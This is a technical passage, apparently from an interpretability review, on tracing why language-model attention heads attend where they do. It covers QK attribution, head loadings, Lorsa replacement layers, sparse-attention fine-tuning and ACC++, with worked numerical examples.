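Normality can also exclude causes that depend on how finely we divide the variables. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. If one variable records which track the train takes, flipping the switch isn't a cause of its arrival. If there are separate variables for "on the left track" and "on the right track", we can hold the first at "no" while leaving the switch set to the left. The train is then on neither track, so the flip counts as a cause. Halpern rejects this witness as abnormal.

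A head that can read a name from either of two copies raises the same issue. Say a feature makes the head put a weight of 0.9 on the first copy and 0.1 on the second, and removing the feature would swap the weights. If the whole pattern is one variable, the feature isn't a cause of the name being copied. If each weight is a separate variable, we can hold the second at 0.1 while the first falls to 0.1. The head then copies the name at only a fifth of the usual strength, and the feature counts as a cause. But a softmax can't produce these weights, because they sum to 0.2 instead of 1. Freezing complete patterns avoids such impossible states, though a frozen pattern can still conflict with its scores.

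There is no agreed standard for what counts as normal inside a language model. One reasonable check is to look for other prompts on which the feature is inactive and the head still divides its attention about evenly. If many such prompts exist, the tested combination is ordinary for the model, even though this prompt wouldn't produce it. If only this feature makes the head attend to position 1, the objection is much stronger.

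Whether the tested state is normal matters more for some claims than for others. "Given the attention pattern, the feature's content contributed 1.0 to the logit" describes a path-specific effect and is true even if the state is abnormal. "The feature caused the model to choose this token" depends on accepting that state as a valid test of causation. Plausibility also matters more when later layers have to respond to the altered state. An edge into a logit is a linear calculation, so no nonlinear layer has to process the inconsistent state. But when Ameisen and colleagues perturb features while holding attention patterns fixed, later MLP layers may receive inputs unlike any in training, and their responses may reveal little about how the model normally works.

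## Tracing causes that act through the attention pattern

A head with two tokens to choose from shows how large an effect a frozen attention pattern can hide. Token A has an attention score of 2 and would add 3 to a logit if the head attended to nothing else. Token B has a score of 0 and would add −1. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head adds

$$0.88 \times 3 + 0.12 \times (-1) \approx 2.52$$

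The head computes each score by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier one. Suppose a single feature at token A supplies A's entire score of 2 through the key vector, but has no effect through the head's OV circuit. Without the feature, both tokens have a score of 0, the head weights them equally, and its output falls to 1.0.

| Item removed | Frozen attribution | Drop in output with a live pattern |
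|---|---|---|
| Content copied from A | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Content copied from B | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Key-side feature at A | 0 | 1.52 |

The first two attributions sum to the head's output and correctly predict the effect of removing the content. But the feature that made the head attend to A gets zero attribution, even though removing it reduces the head's output by 60%. A gradient taken through the softmax would give the feature a nonzero attribution but predict a drop of only 0.84, because small changes in the scores barely change the weights when one weight is near 1.

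### What the frozen graph shows

In an attribution graph, the 2.64 becomes an edge from the copied token to the answer, but the graph doesn't show why the token was copied. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". They concede that the resulting graph might be a step backward, since earlier work on small models had explained why induction heads attend where they do.

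Their other example is a multiple-choice question that asks in what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model picked 1945, which is the interesting step. That step depends on attention, because freezing the attention patterns fixes the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues also found three features active on the option that seems correct. Activating them on option C made the model answer "C". They could not tell whether these features caused any head to attend to the option, or whether a matching "need an answer" feature existed at the end of the prompt. The model might instead tag each letter and its option with a shared identifier and use it to find the letter.

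Freezing attention patterns remains common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds attribution graphs for an image generator, treats attention probabilities as constants and leaves explaining why the model attends where it does to future work. Freezing also makes the graphs harder to test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) checks groups of features by swapping them in a model whose attention can change in response, and suggests that this mismatch with the frozen graph explains some of its remaining failures.

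### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Before the softmax, the attention score is bilinear. If we fix the residual stream at the key position, the score is linear in the residual stream at the query position, and the reverse also holds. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to explain attention patterns. They write the residual stream at each position as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a bias and an error:

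$$x_i = \sum_m a_m v_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n a_n v_n + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $i$ is the query position and $j$ the key position, $a$ stands for a feature's activation and $v$ for its decoder vector. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives the QK attribution:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m a_n\, v_m^T W_{QK} v_n + \sum_m a_m v_m^T W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j) + \sum_n a_n (b+\varepsilon_i)^T W_{QK} v_n + (b+\varepsilon_i)^T W_{QK}(b+\varepsilon_j)$$

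with $W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K$. The first sum contains one term for every pair of active features, and the rest involve a bias or an error on at least one side. If the model normalizes the residual stream before computing queries and keys, we first divide each vector by the frozen scale at its position. The terms add up to the score exactly.

Ge and colleagues had already expanded scores this way in GPT-2 Small, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same formula from the weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead divides the score among subspaces of the query and key vectors, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides it among pieces of the weight matrices.

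Token A's score of 2 might break down as follows, with one feature active on each side:

| Query side | Key-side feature | Key-side bias | Key-side error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Bias | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Error | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 2.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

The column total of 2.0 is what A's score loses if we remove the key-side feature, and it explains the drop from 2.52 to 1.0. The row total of 1.3 is the corresponding loss for the query-side feature. Both totals include the 1.5, so adding them would count it twice. QK attribution doesn't split the 1.5 between the two features.

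The query-side feature also affects B's score, since the head compares the same query vector with every key. Its interaction with the key-side bias adds −0.3 to the score at every position, as long as the normalization scales are equal. Adding the same number to all scores doesn't change the softmax output, so this term doesn't affect the attention pattern. If the query-side feature has no other interaction at B, removing it leaves scores of 0.7 and 0.3, and the output falls to 1.39.

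The results are in units of attention score, whereas graph edges are in units of feature activation or logits. To convert between them, we have to change the scores and recompute the softmax, as in these examples.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

QK attributions are only useful for heads that matter to the output, so we need to know which heads carry a given edge. This is hard to compute in a graph built from transcoders, because a backward pass gives only the sum over all paths between two features, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the distance between the layers. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

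Kamath and colleagues solve it by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. They call this checkpointing. A route through two heads in successive layers then becomes two edges with a feature between them. Several heads in one layer can still share an edge, but each now contributes a single term, its head loading:

$$\text{loading}_h = a_s\, a_t\,\left(v_t^T\, W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

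where $s$ is the source feature, $t$ the target feature, and $A^h_{ts}$ the weight with which head $h$ attends from the target's position to the source's. (In a model that normalizes before attention, the scale at the source's position also divides this.) Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the target 1.5:

| Head | Weight product | Attention weight | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 |
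| 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.30 |

Head 3 attends to the source much more than head 2 does, but it contributes negatively to the target. The attention pattern alone therefore doesn't show which heads are responsible for an edge.

This formula uses the target's activation and decoder vector because the encoder of a sparse autoencoder serves only to infer activations. In a transcoder graph, the target's encoder is part of the replacement model and determines the size of the edge. Edge sizes in the two kinds of graph are therefore not comparable.

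One way to checkpoint is to train sparse autoencoders on the output of each attention layer and keep the transcoders for the MLPs. Another is to use a trained replacement for the attention layers. Kamath and colleagues tried both and found that errors built up in the residual stream from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions, so they chose sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer.

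The drawback is a loss of linearity. An edge between features in adjacent layers now has three parts, which run through the attention heads, the residual connection, and the MLP. The MLP part no longer has a transcoder to make it linear, so it has to be estimated from a gradient, which may hold only for this prompt. For example, a neuron that is off on the prompt has a gradient of zero, so the edge omits the effect of a feature that keeps the neuron off.

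The full procedure for a puzzling edge is then:

1. Compute the head loadings and pick the heads with the largest ones.
2. For each of these heads, list the QK terms between the edge's two positions in order of size.
3. Trace the important query-side and key-side features back through the graph like any other features.
4. Change those features only where the chosen heads compute their queries or keys, and see whether the attention pattern and the output respond as expected.

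The fourth step tests the causal path through the attention pattern, which freezing removes. If we change a feature only in the key, the head may attend elsewhere, but the content at the original position doesn't change.

The QK terms are lists attached to edges, which are still computed with frozen attention patterns. An influence score computed from these edges is therefore zero for a feature that acts only through a head's keys, and ordinary pruning may remove that feature from the graph.

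### Repeated names and rhymes

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that a small set of heads carries the edges from the "Sally" features to "say Sally". The QK attributions suggest that these heads combine two heuristics, attending to any name and attending specifically to names of aunts and uncles. The match is partly on a category, unlike in the textbook account of induction.

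To test this, the researchers selected the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads, and varied the strength of the "name of aunt/uncle" features on the "Sally" token within those heads' QK circuits. When they removed the features, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. It probably takes so many heads because later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When the researchers froze the patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

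The "Sally" token also needs the information that it follows "Aunt". Most edges between the two tokens connect an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature, and nearly all the strong edges run through the same few heads. These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because "first name" features on the query side interact with "title preceding name" features on the key side, which respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". We can therefore trace how the earlier "Aunt" influences the answer, which the frozen graph does not show.

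Kamath and colleagues left out the effect of position, which must matter if a text mentions several people with titles. Evidence from another model suggests that there is no single rule. Saanum (2025) found that when a token has occurred several times, some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attend more to the token that followed its last occurrence, while others attend more to the one that followed its first. The attention of some heads also depends on what came before each occurrence.

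When the name is changed to "Aunt Mary Sue", the text ends in "Aunt Mary" and the model predicts "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interact with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of aunt/uncle" features interact with one another. The cross terms between these two matches, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are weak.

This matters for how we summarize a QK attribution. Consider two possible heads:

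| Query-side feature | Head 1: "after Mary" | Head 1: "aunt/uncle" | Head 2: "after Mary" | Head 2: "aunt/uncle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "aunt/uncle" | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both heads have a score of 2, and every feature has a total of 1, so the heads look the same if we list only the totals for each feature. But on a prompt where the query side has only "Mary" and the key side only "aunt/uncle", the first head has a score of 0 and the second 0.5. The pairs are therefore worth looking at as well as the totals. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* displays both for Qwen3-1.7B, in graphs that use a trained sparse replacement for attention.

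Later work found looser kinds of matching. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays a head's behaviour on a wide range of text and computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attends from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair combines a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as a literal induction head would copy a word. A frozen graph would contain only the copied line break, because the rhyme affects only where the head attends.

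### Multiple-choice questions

For the question about World War II, the head loadings again point to a fairly small group of heads. Their scores for the right option come from "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the contribution involves only the query-side bias, so the heads have a general tendency to attend to correct answers, which is stronger when the context is a multiple-choice question. This supports the hypothesis that could not be tested with the frozen graph.

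Kamath and colleagues tested this mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B and, in other runs, injecting them into option A or C. They report that the experiments validated it. They were less able to explain how the model recognizes 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features seem to depend on features for 1945 as the end of the war and on "end of World War 2" features in the question, but error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens.

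An experiment with other models raises doubts about how general this mechanism is. *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, a LessWrong post, points out that a model reading from left to right can't mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options. Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct still answered 91.8% of a set of easy science questions correctly in that order, compared with 98.6% with the question first. The post ranks attention heads by their direct effect on the correct answer and finds nearly the same heads at the top in both orders. The same was true of two smaller Llama models on simpler tasks.

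This shows that "correct answer" features can't be the only mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the models don't use them when the question comes first, and the post acknowledges that both mechanisms might rely on the same heads. A head's direct effect depends on what it copies, and it can copy the same letter for different reasons. With the options first, for example, it might compare the question directly with the content of each option. QK attributions for both orders could settle whether the Llama models use "correct answer" features when the question comes first.

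The HeadVis study makes a shared head more plausible. Luger and colleagues looked at the texts that most activated one of Claude's answer-selection heads and found no multiple-choice questions among them. The head also took part in classifying sentiment and in following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, a feature on the key side marked some content as relevant, and a feature on the query side indicated that the model was about to produce such content. The features differed from case to case, and the key-side ones are nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. The researchers' best guess is that the head has one general function, though they looked at only a handful of examples and can't yet state the function precisely enough to test it.

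QK attributions can also explain why a head fails to attend. Anthropic studied 129 two-option questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a statement of harmful intent preceded the question, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so the model still seemed to represent which answer was right. But the answer-selection heads no longer attended reliably to the correct option.

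The cause was a feature for refusing and redirecting on the query side, which interacted negatively with "harm detection" features on the key side and so lowered the attention score. This interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in the same kind of head. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" features. Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing it only on the query side of some heads in the middle layers.

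The query-side result is strong evidence that refusal acts through attention here, but the experiments don't fully establish which key-side features it acts on. Suppressing the "harm detection" feature on the correct option didn't consistently help, while strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Harm detection may be spread over more features and layers, and error terms also interact with the refusal feature in ways that are still unclear.

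### Opposites and false statements

Claude completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The frozen graph has edges from "small" features to "large" features. Researchers had suspected that special attention heads reverse the meaning of what they copy, but the graph couldn't show which heads these were or what made them active on this prompt.

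Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of heads carries the edges, and that "opposite" features on the query side help determine where these heads attend. When they suppressed those features, the model became much less likely to predict the French word for "large" and began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses the same kind of analysis to explain an attention edge in another "opposite" example, in a model with sparser attention.

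In the antonym case, the frozen graph at least contains the change from small to large. It contains much less of the computation for the yes-or-no question "The color of a banana is yellow?" Claude outputs "Yes" to this prompt and "No" when "yellow" is replaced with "red". The "Yes" output traces back to a feature for plausible properties of things, and the "No" output to a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive strong input from the "banana" token, largely through generic noun features. These inputs differ somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explains the different answers.

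The difference lies in which heads carry the edges:

| Stated colour | Score of "concordance heads" | Score of "discordance heads" | Feature that results | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Raised | Lowered | Plausible properties | Yes |
| Red | Lowered | Raised | Discordant statements | No |

Both groups of heads attend from the colour word back to "banana". In the concordance heads, yellow and banana features interact positively, while red and banana features interact negatively. The signs are reversed in the discordance heads. The two groups turn what they copy from "banana" into different features at the colour word, so the decision depends on which group attends.

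To test this, Kamath and colleagues started with the prompt about a yellow banana and changed only the query-side input to these heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No" even at moderate strengths. Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was also enough to flip an answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, and "Yes" requires every check to pass.

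This seems to be the most convincing of the cases. The intervention affected two groups of heads with opposite signs, and the answer, as predicted. The same heads also respond differently to "18+5=23?" and "18+6=23?". Here a query-side feature for numbers separated by an interval of 5 interacts with the "5" or "6". Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model computes the sum and then compares it with 23. They call their conclusions preliminary, and it isn't yet known which kinds of statement these heads can check.

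The HeadVis study describes a head with a related behaviour. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, though one of the five was in a different country. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, the representations of a country and its own cities are positively correlated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, the average is −0.47, so the head attends less to cities that match the country.

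In a stranger example, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a", and QK attribution helped to explain why. The strongest feature pair was an Ivory Coast feature and a Zambia feature at the "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied the Zambia feature there from the name of a Zambian charity. A cause can therefore act through one head's OV circuit and then through another head's QK circuit, and a graph with frozen attention patterns omits the second step.

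Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. Across 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27. Most drew more attention than Zambia but far less than Ivory Coast, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the original attention.

### What QK attribution still leaves out

The most important thing QK attribution misses is competition between positions, because it explains one score at a time while the softmax compares all of them. Suppose a head gives a score of 5 to a preferred token, 2 to a second-best token, and 0 to one other token. The second-best token gets a weight of 0.05 if the preferred token is present and 0.88 if it is absent, but its QK attribution is the same in both cases. Luger and colleagues note that a head could implement a rule like "attend to A if present, otherwise B" in this way, and that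 their analysis of single pairs of tokens would miss it.

For two positions, we can get around this by explaining a difference. Since the softmax divides exponentials by a common sum,

$$\log \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

In the example with tokens A and B, the logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is 2, the difference between their scores. We can split this difference into terms for pairs of features, just as we split a single score, and terms that are the same at both positions cancel. We still have to choose the competing position. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms at every position, including negative terms, but they have no automatic way to find the suppressed positions that matter.

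Head loadings can also miss heads that matter because they are inactive, since a head that doesn't attend to a token carries almost nothing from it. On the prompt about a yellow banana, the discordance heads would have small loadings because they are correctly inactive. Comparing the prompt with one about a red banana reveals them. A claim that depends on a head staying inactive usually requires a second prompt on which the head is active.

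Position also causes a problem, because many models use rotary position encodings, which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. The matrix between two features then depends on the distance between the tokens. In a two-dimensional example where the angle grows by one radian per token, identical query and key vectors of length 1 have a score of 0.54 at a distance of one token and −0.99 at a distance of three. The same pair of features can therefore increase attention at one distance and decrease it at another. We can still compute the terms for a particular distance, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does this separately for each head and offset. But no feature in the residual stream represents the distance, so the list doesn't show how much of a term is due to distance.

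Normalization remains frozen too. If a feature increases the norm of the residual stream at the query position and raises the normalization scale there by a quarter, all the attention scores computed from that position shrink. Token A's score falls from 2 to 1.6, its weight from 0.88 to 0.83, and the head's output from 2.52 to 2.33. The feature has flattened the attention pattern, but the QK attribution contains no term for this effect. To measure it, we have to remove the feature and recompute the scale and the softmax.

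The number of terms also grows quickly. With 200 active features on each side, a single attention score has 40,000 feature pairs. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 pairs of positions for each head, or about 200 million feature pairs per head. Head loadings make the search manageable by limiting it to a few heads and positions. The result can still be hard to interpret if the score is the sum of many small terms, or if a behaviour is spread over several heads. Ameisen and colleagues warned that when several heads share a behaviour, the QK circuits of individual heads could even be misleading.

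Errors do more damage in a product, such as an attention score, than in a sum. Suppose the features account for 80% of the part of the query vector that matters for a score, and 80% of the corresponding part of the key vector. Pairs of features then account for only 64% of the score, and the remaining 36% involves an error on at least one side. A published QK attribution should therefore state how much of the score comes from pairs of features, how much involves a bias, and how much involves an error, rather than only list the strongest pairs.

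Even a complete explanation of one score may not reveal the rule that a head follows. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second token of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" in "1776". The QK attributions pair a feature for the "1" with a feature for the particular three digits, which suggests that the head handles all years from 1000 to 1999. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

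## Replacing or simplifying attention so that its patterns can be traced

QK attribution explains the scores of a model's own attention heads, but individual heads can be hard to interpret. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite an earlier study that tried to interpret the heads of GPT-2 and failed for more than 90%. They suspect the cause is attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads share a single job. If they are right, a list of the features behind one head's score would mix the reasons for different jobs and cover only part of each.

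Researchers have trained replacements for attention layers, fine-tuned models to attend to fewer positions, and split the original attention scores along directions taken from a head's weights. Some of these methods still freeze the attention pattern. Others identify what raised a position's score, which isn't always why that position received the most attention.

### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe preliminary work at Anthropic on a dictionary for attention layers, the multi-token transcoder. It works in three steps:

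1. An encoder reads the residual stream at every position and computes feature activations, as in a sparse autoencoder.
2. Each feature has a learned weight for every head of the original layer. The feature mixes the heads' attention patterns in these proportions and uses the mixture to move its activation to later positions.
3. A decoder writes the feature's direction into the residual stream where the activation arrives.

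Suppose a feature has a weight of 0.5 for one head and 1.0 for another, and on some prompt these heads attend from the last token to "Sally" with weights of 0.8 and 0.3. The mixed weight is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 1.0 \times 0.3 = 0.7$, so an activation of 2 on "Sally" arrives at the last token as 1.4. The 0.8 and 0.3 come from the original run, so the transcoder shows what moved and which heads moved it, but it doesn't explain why the heads attended as they did.

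Jermyn and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had attention patterns that a person could describe. For example, one attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. This is moderate evidence that the model spreads single functions across several heads.

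The researchers also tried the simpler approach of adding sparse autoencoder features for attention layer outputs to attribution graphs. These features show the layer and position where each attention step happens. They improved the graphs less than the researchers had expected, because they often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from the graph.

Replacing the patterns themselves proved harder. In one attempt, Jermyn and colleagues trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate the original attention layer. Some of its heads did recognizable jobs such as induction, but the results were messy. The layer was difficult to scale to many heads, and the researchers had no clear measure for choosing among the many possible training objectives. They still thought the approach could probably work.

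Their other attempt, QK diagonalization, learns matched pairs of query-side and key-side features. Each query-side feature interacts only with its partner, which avoids the long list of cross terms in a QK attribution. The products of the pairs add up to attention scores, which a softmax turns into a pattern. In the version where every feature reads a single direction, the researchers struggled to get the normalized error below about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. Roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the method captured, and adding more features didn't help. Some of these were interesting, such as one for induction on surnames. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that single directions can't capture how patterns form.

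### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He and colleagues ran into a similar limit and designed around it. Their Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa) also imitates an attention layer with a much wider one, but it simplifies only what each head copies. A Lorsa head $h$ reads one number from each position, weights these numbers with its own attention pattern, and writes the sum along one fixed direction:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\,(w_v^h \cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top } K} z_i^h\, w_o^h$$

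Only the $K$ heads with the largest $z$ at a position contribute to the output there. The query and key vectors are as wide as in the original model, because performance fell considerably when the researchers made them narrower. Groups of Lorsa heads share one QK circuit to save parameters.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
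| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Original attention parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters per layer | 18 million | 512 million |

The replacement has eight times as many parameters as the attention it imitates. He and colleagues trained it on 800 million tokens for each model.

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M, for example, performs induction for the word "you". On the query side, its pattern depends mainly on features for the current token, such as "thank". On the key side, it depends on features for "the previous token was 'thank'" and "the current token is 'you'". Two of the original heads share this job almost equally, so a QK attribution for either one would have described about half of it, mixed with whatever else that head does. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to jobs that several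 original heads share.

Other Lorsa heads split a task into smaller parts than a person might. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads in Llama-3.1-8B bring information about the 36 to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 satisfies all three conditions.

To measure interpretability more broadly, He and colleagues used an automated test on samples of 100 heads or features from Pythia-160M. In 24 comparisons across layers, Lorsa heads scored significantly higher than sparse autoencoder features in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. In the conference version of the paper, they also report induction heads that match characters instead of whole tokens.

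These results concern what the heads seem to do, and Lorsa's design limits what we can learn about the original attention patterns from Lorsa patterns. Lorsa heads share QK circuits in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama, and some groups have no obvious common purpose. An explanation of one head's pattern may therefore include features that matter only to other heads in its group.

Training also compares only the outputs of the two layers. If a name occurs twice and both copies carry the same content, a Lorsa head that attends to the first copy produces the same output as an original head that attends to the second, so the training loss doesn't penalize the difference. Before we use an explanation of why a Lorsa head attends to a position to explain the model's attention, we should check that the original heads attend to the same position.

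### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the Fudan University group that developed Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders to build complete replacement models, which have sparse substitutes for both the attention and the MLP layers. OpenMOSS announced these models in *Llamascopium* in February 2026. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that Neuronpedia users can generate the corresponding graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

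In these graphs, Lorsa heads are nodes alongside the transcoder features. An attention step that is part of an edge in an ordinary attribution graph therefore has its own node, with a position and layer. When a user selects a Lorsa node, Neuronpedia shows the QK attributions for its attention from one position to another. This is the most convenient way to examine what produces an attention pattern without writing code, but it is available for only one small model.

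Replacing attention with Lorsa adds a second source of reconstruction error, and Kamath and colleagues gave up on a trained attention replacement because of this problem. Their experience may not apply to Qwen3-1.7B, but it is a good reason to add up the error edges into a Lorsa node before relying on the node's list of contributors.

### Making the model's attention sparse

We can also change the model, so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* fine-tunes an existing model until nearly all its attention weights are exactly zero. Each pair of positions receives a gate $g_{ij}$, which is either open (1) or closed (0) and multiplies the ordinary attention weight:

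$$g_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\,A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns their product into the probability that the gate opens. Training minimizes the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the model's loss. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the limit and eases when the loss exceeds it.

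| | GPT-2 (124M) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss, met to within 0.01 | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Share of attention edges left | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Length of training sequences | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |

In GPT-2, this leaves fewer than ten gates open per head on a 64-token text. The sparse OLMo model kept most of its performance on a set of benchmarks.

To find out whether attribution graphs became simpler, the researchers trained cross-layer transcoders for the original and the sparse GPT-2 and computed ten pruned graphs. For each edge, they measured how much of it ran through each head and each key-query pair. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the total. The calculation for one graph took minutes instead of hours, because pairs with closed gates need no attribution. The researchers didn't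 repeat this on OLMo-7B because training the transcoders would have taken too much compute.

On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the logit for "small", compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. With so few heads, the researchers could trace what influenced the heads' queries and keys. The queries depended mainly on features for bracketed tokens, and the keys on features for "opposite" and "large". The paper describes this as agreeing with what Kamath and colleagues found in Claude, but the agreement is loose, since the "opposite" features in Claude acted on the query side.

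The edges in these graphs still treat attention patterns as constants. Sparsity leaves few enough patterns that explaining them is feasible, but they are the patterns of a different model. In a letter-copying task, nine heads were enough to explain 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, whereas the original needed 61. In a toy experiment on two-digit addition, two models both answered correctly but used attention very differently. The ordinary model spread information about each digit across all positions, while the one trained with a sparsity penalty attended to the digits it had to add, and to the carry only when there was one. An explanation of the sparse model therefore shows one way to do the task, and only further tests can show whether the original does it the same way.

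### Finding the signals that make a head attend

ACC++, short for an improved form of "attention-causal communication", needs neither a replacement nor fine-tuning. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start from the singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of paired directions. The attention score becomes

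$$s_{ij} = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)\,(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

where $u_k$ is a direction on the query side, $v_k$ is its partner on the key side, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of their interaction. The residual stream $x_i$ is in turn a sum of the outputs of earlier components. Franco and colleagues call what one component writes along one of these directions a signal. To explain why a head attends from one position to another, ACC++ does the following:

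1. List all the signals at the query position, and compute what each adds to the score of every position the head could attend to.
2. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax. The ranking uses Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual values.
3. Remove the signals one by one, starting with the highest-ranked, and recompute the attention weight each time. Stop when it falls below a threshold.
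4. Repeat the procedure for signals on the key side.

The removed signals are the explanation. To build a circuit, the researchers start with heads that directly affect the answer's logit, then apply the same steps to every earlier head they find.

The second step corrects a weakness of earlier methods. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) followed only positive contributions to a score, although it reported that strongly negative contributions help determine when a head doesn't attend. The original ACC also worked with scores, using a linear approximation.

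Suppose a head gives token A a score of 2 and token B a score of 0, and two query-side signals produce these scores:

| Signal | Added to A's score | Added to B's score | A's attention weight without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| Q | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.50 |

With both signals present, A's weight is 0.88. Signal P supplies three quarters of A's score, but removing it leaves that weight unchanged because B's score falls by the same amount. The head prefers A because of signal Q, which acts mainly by lowering B's score. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole rise from 0.50 to 0.88 to Q and none of it to P.

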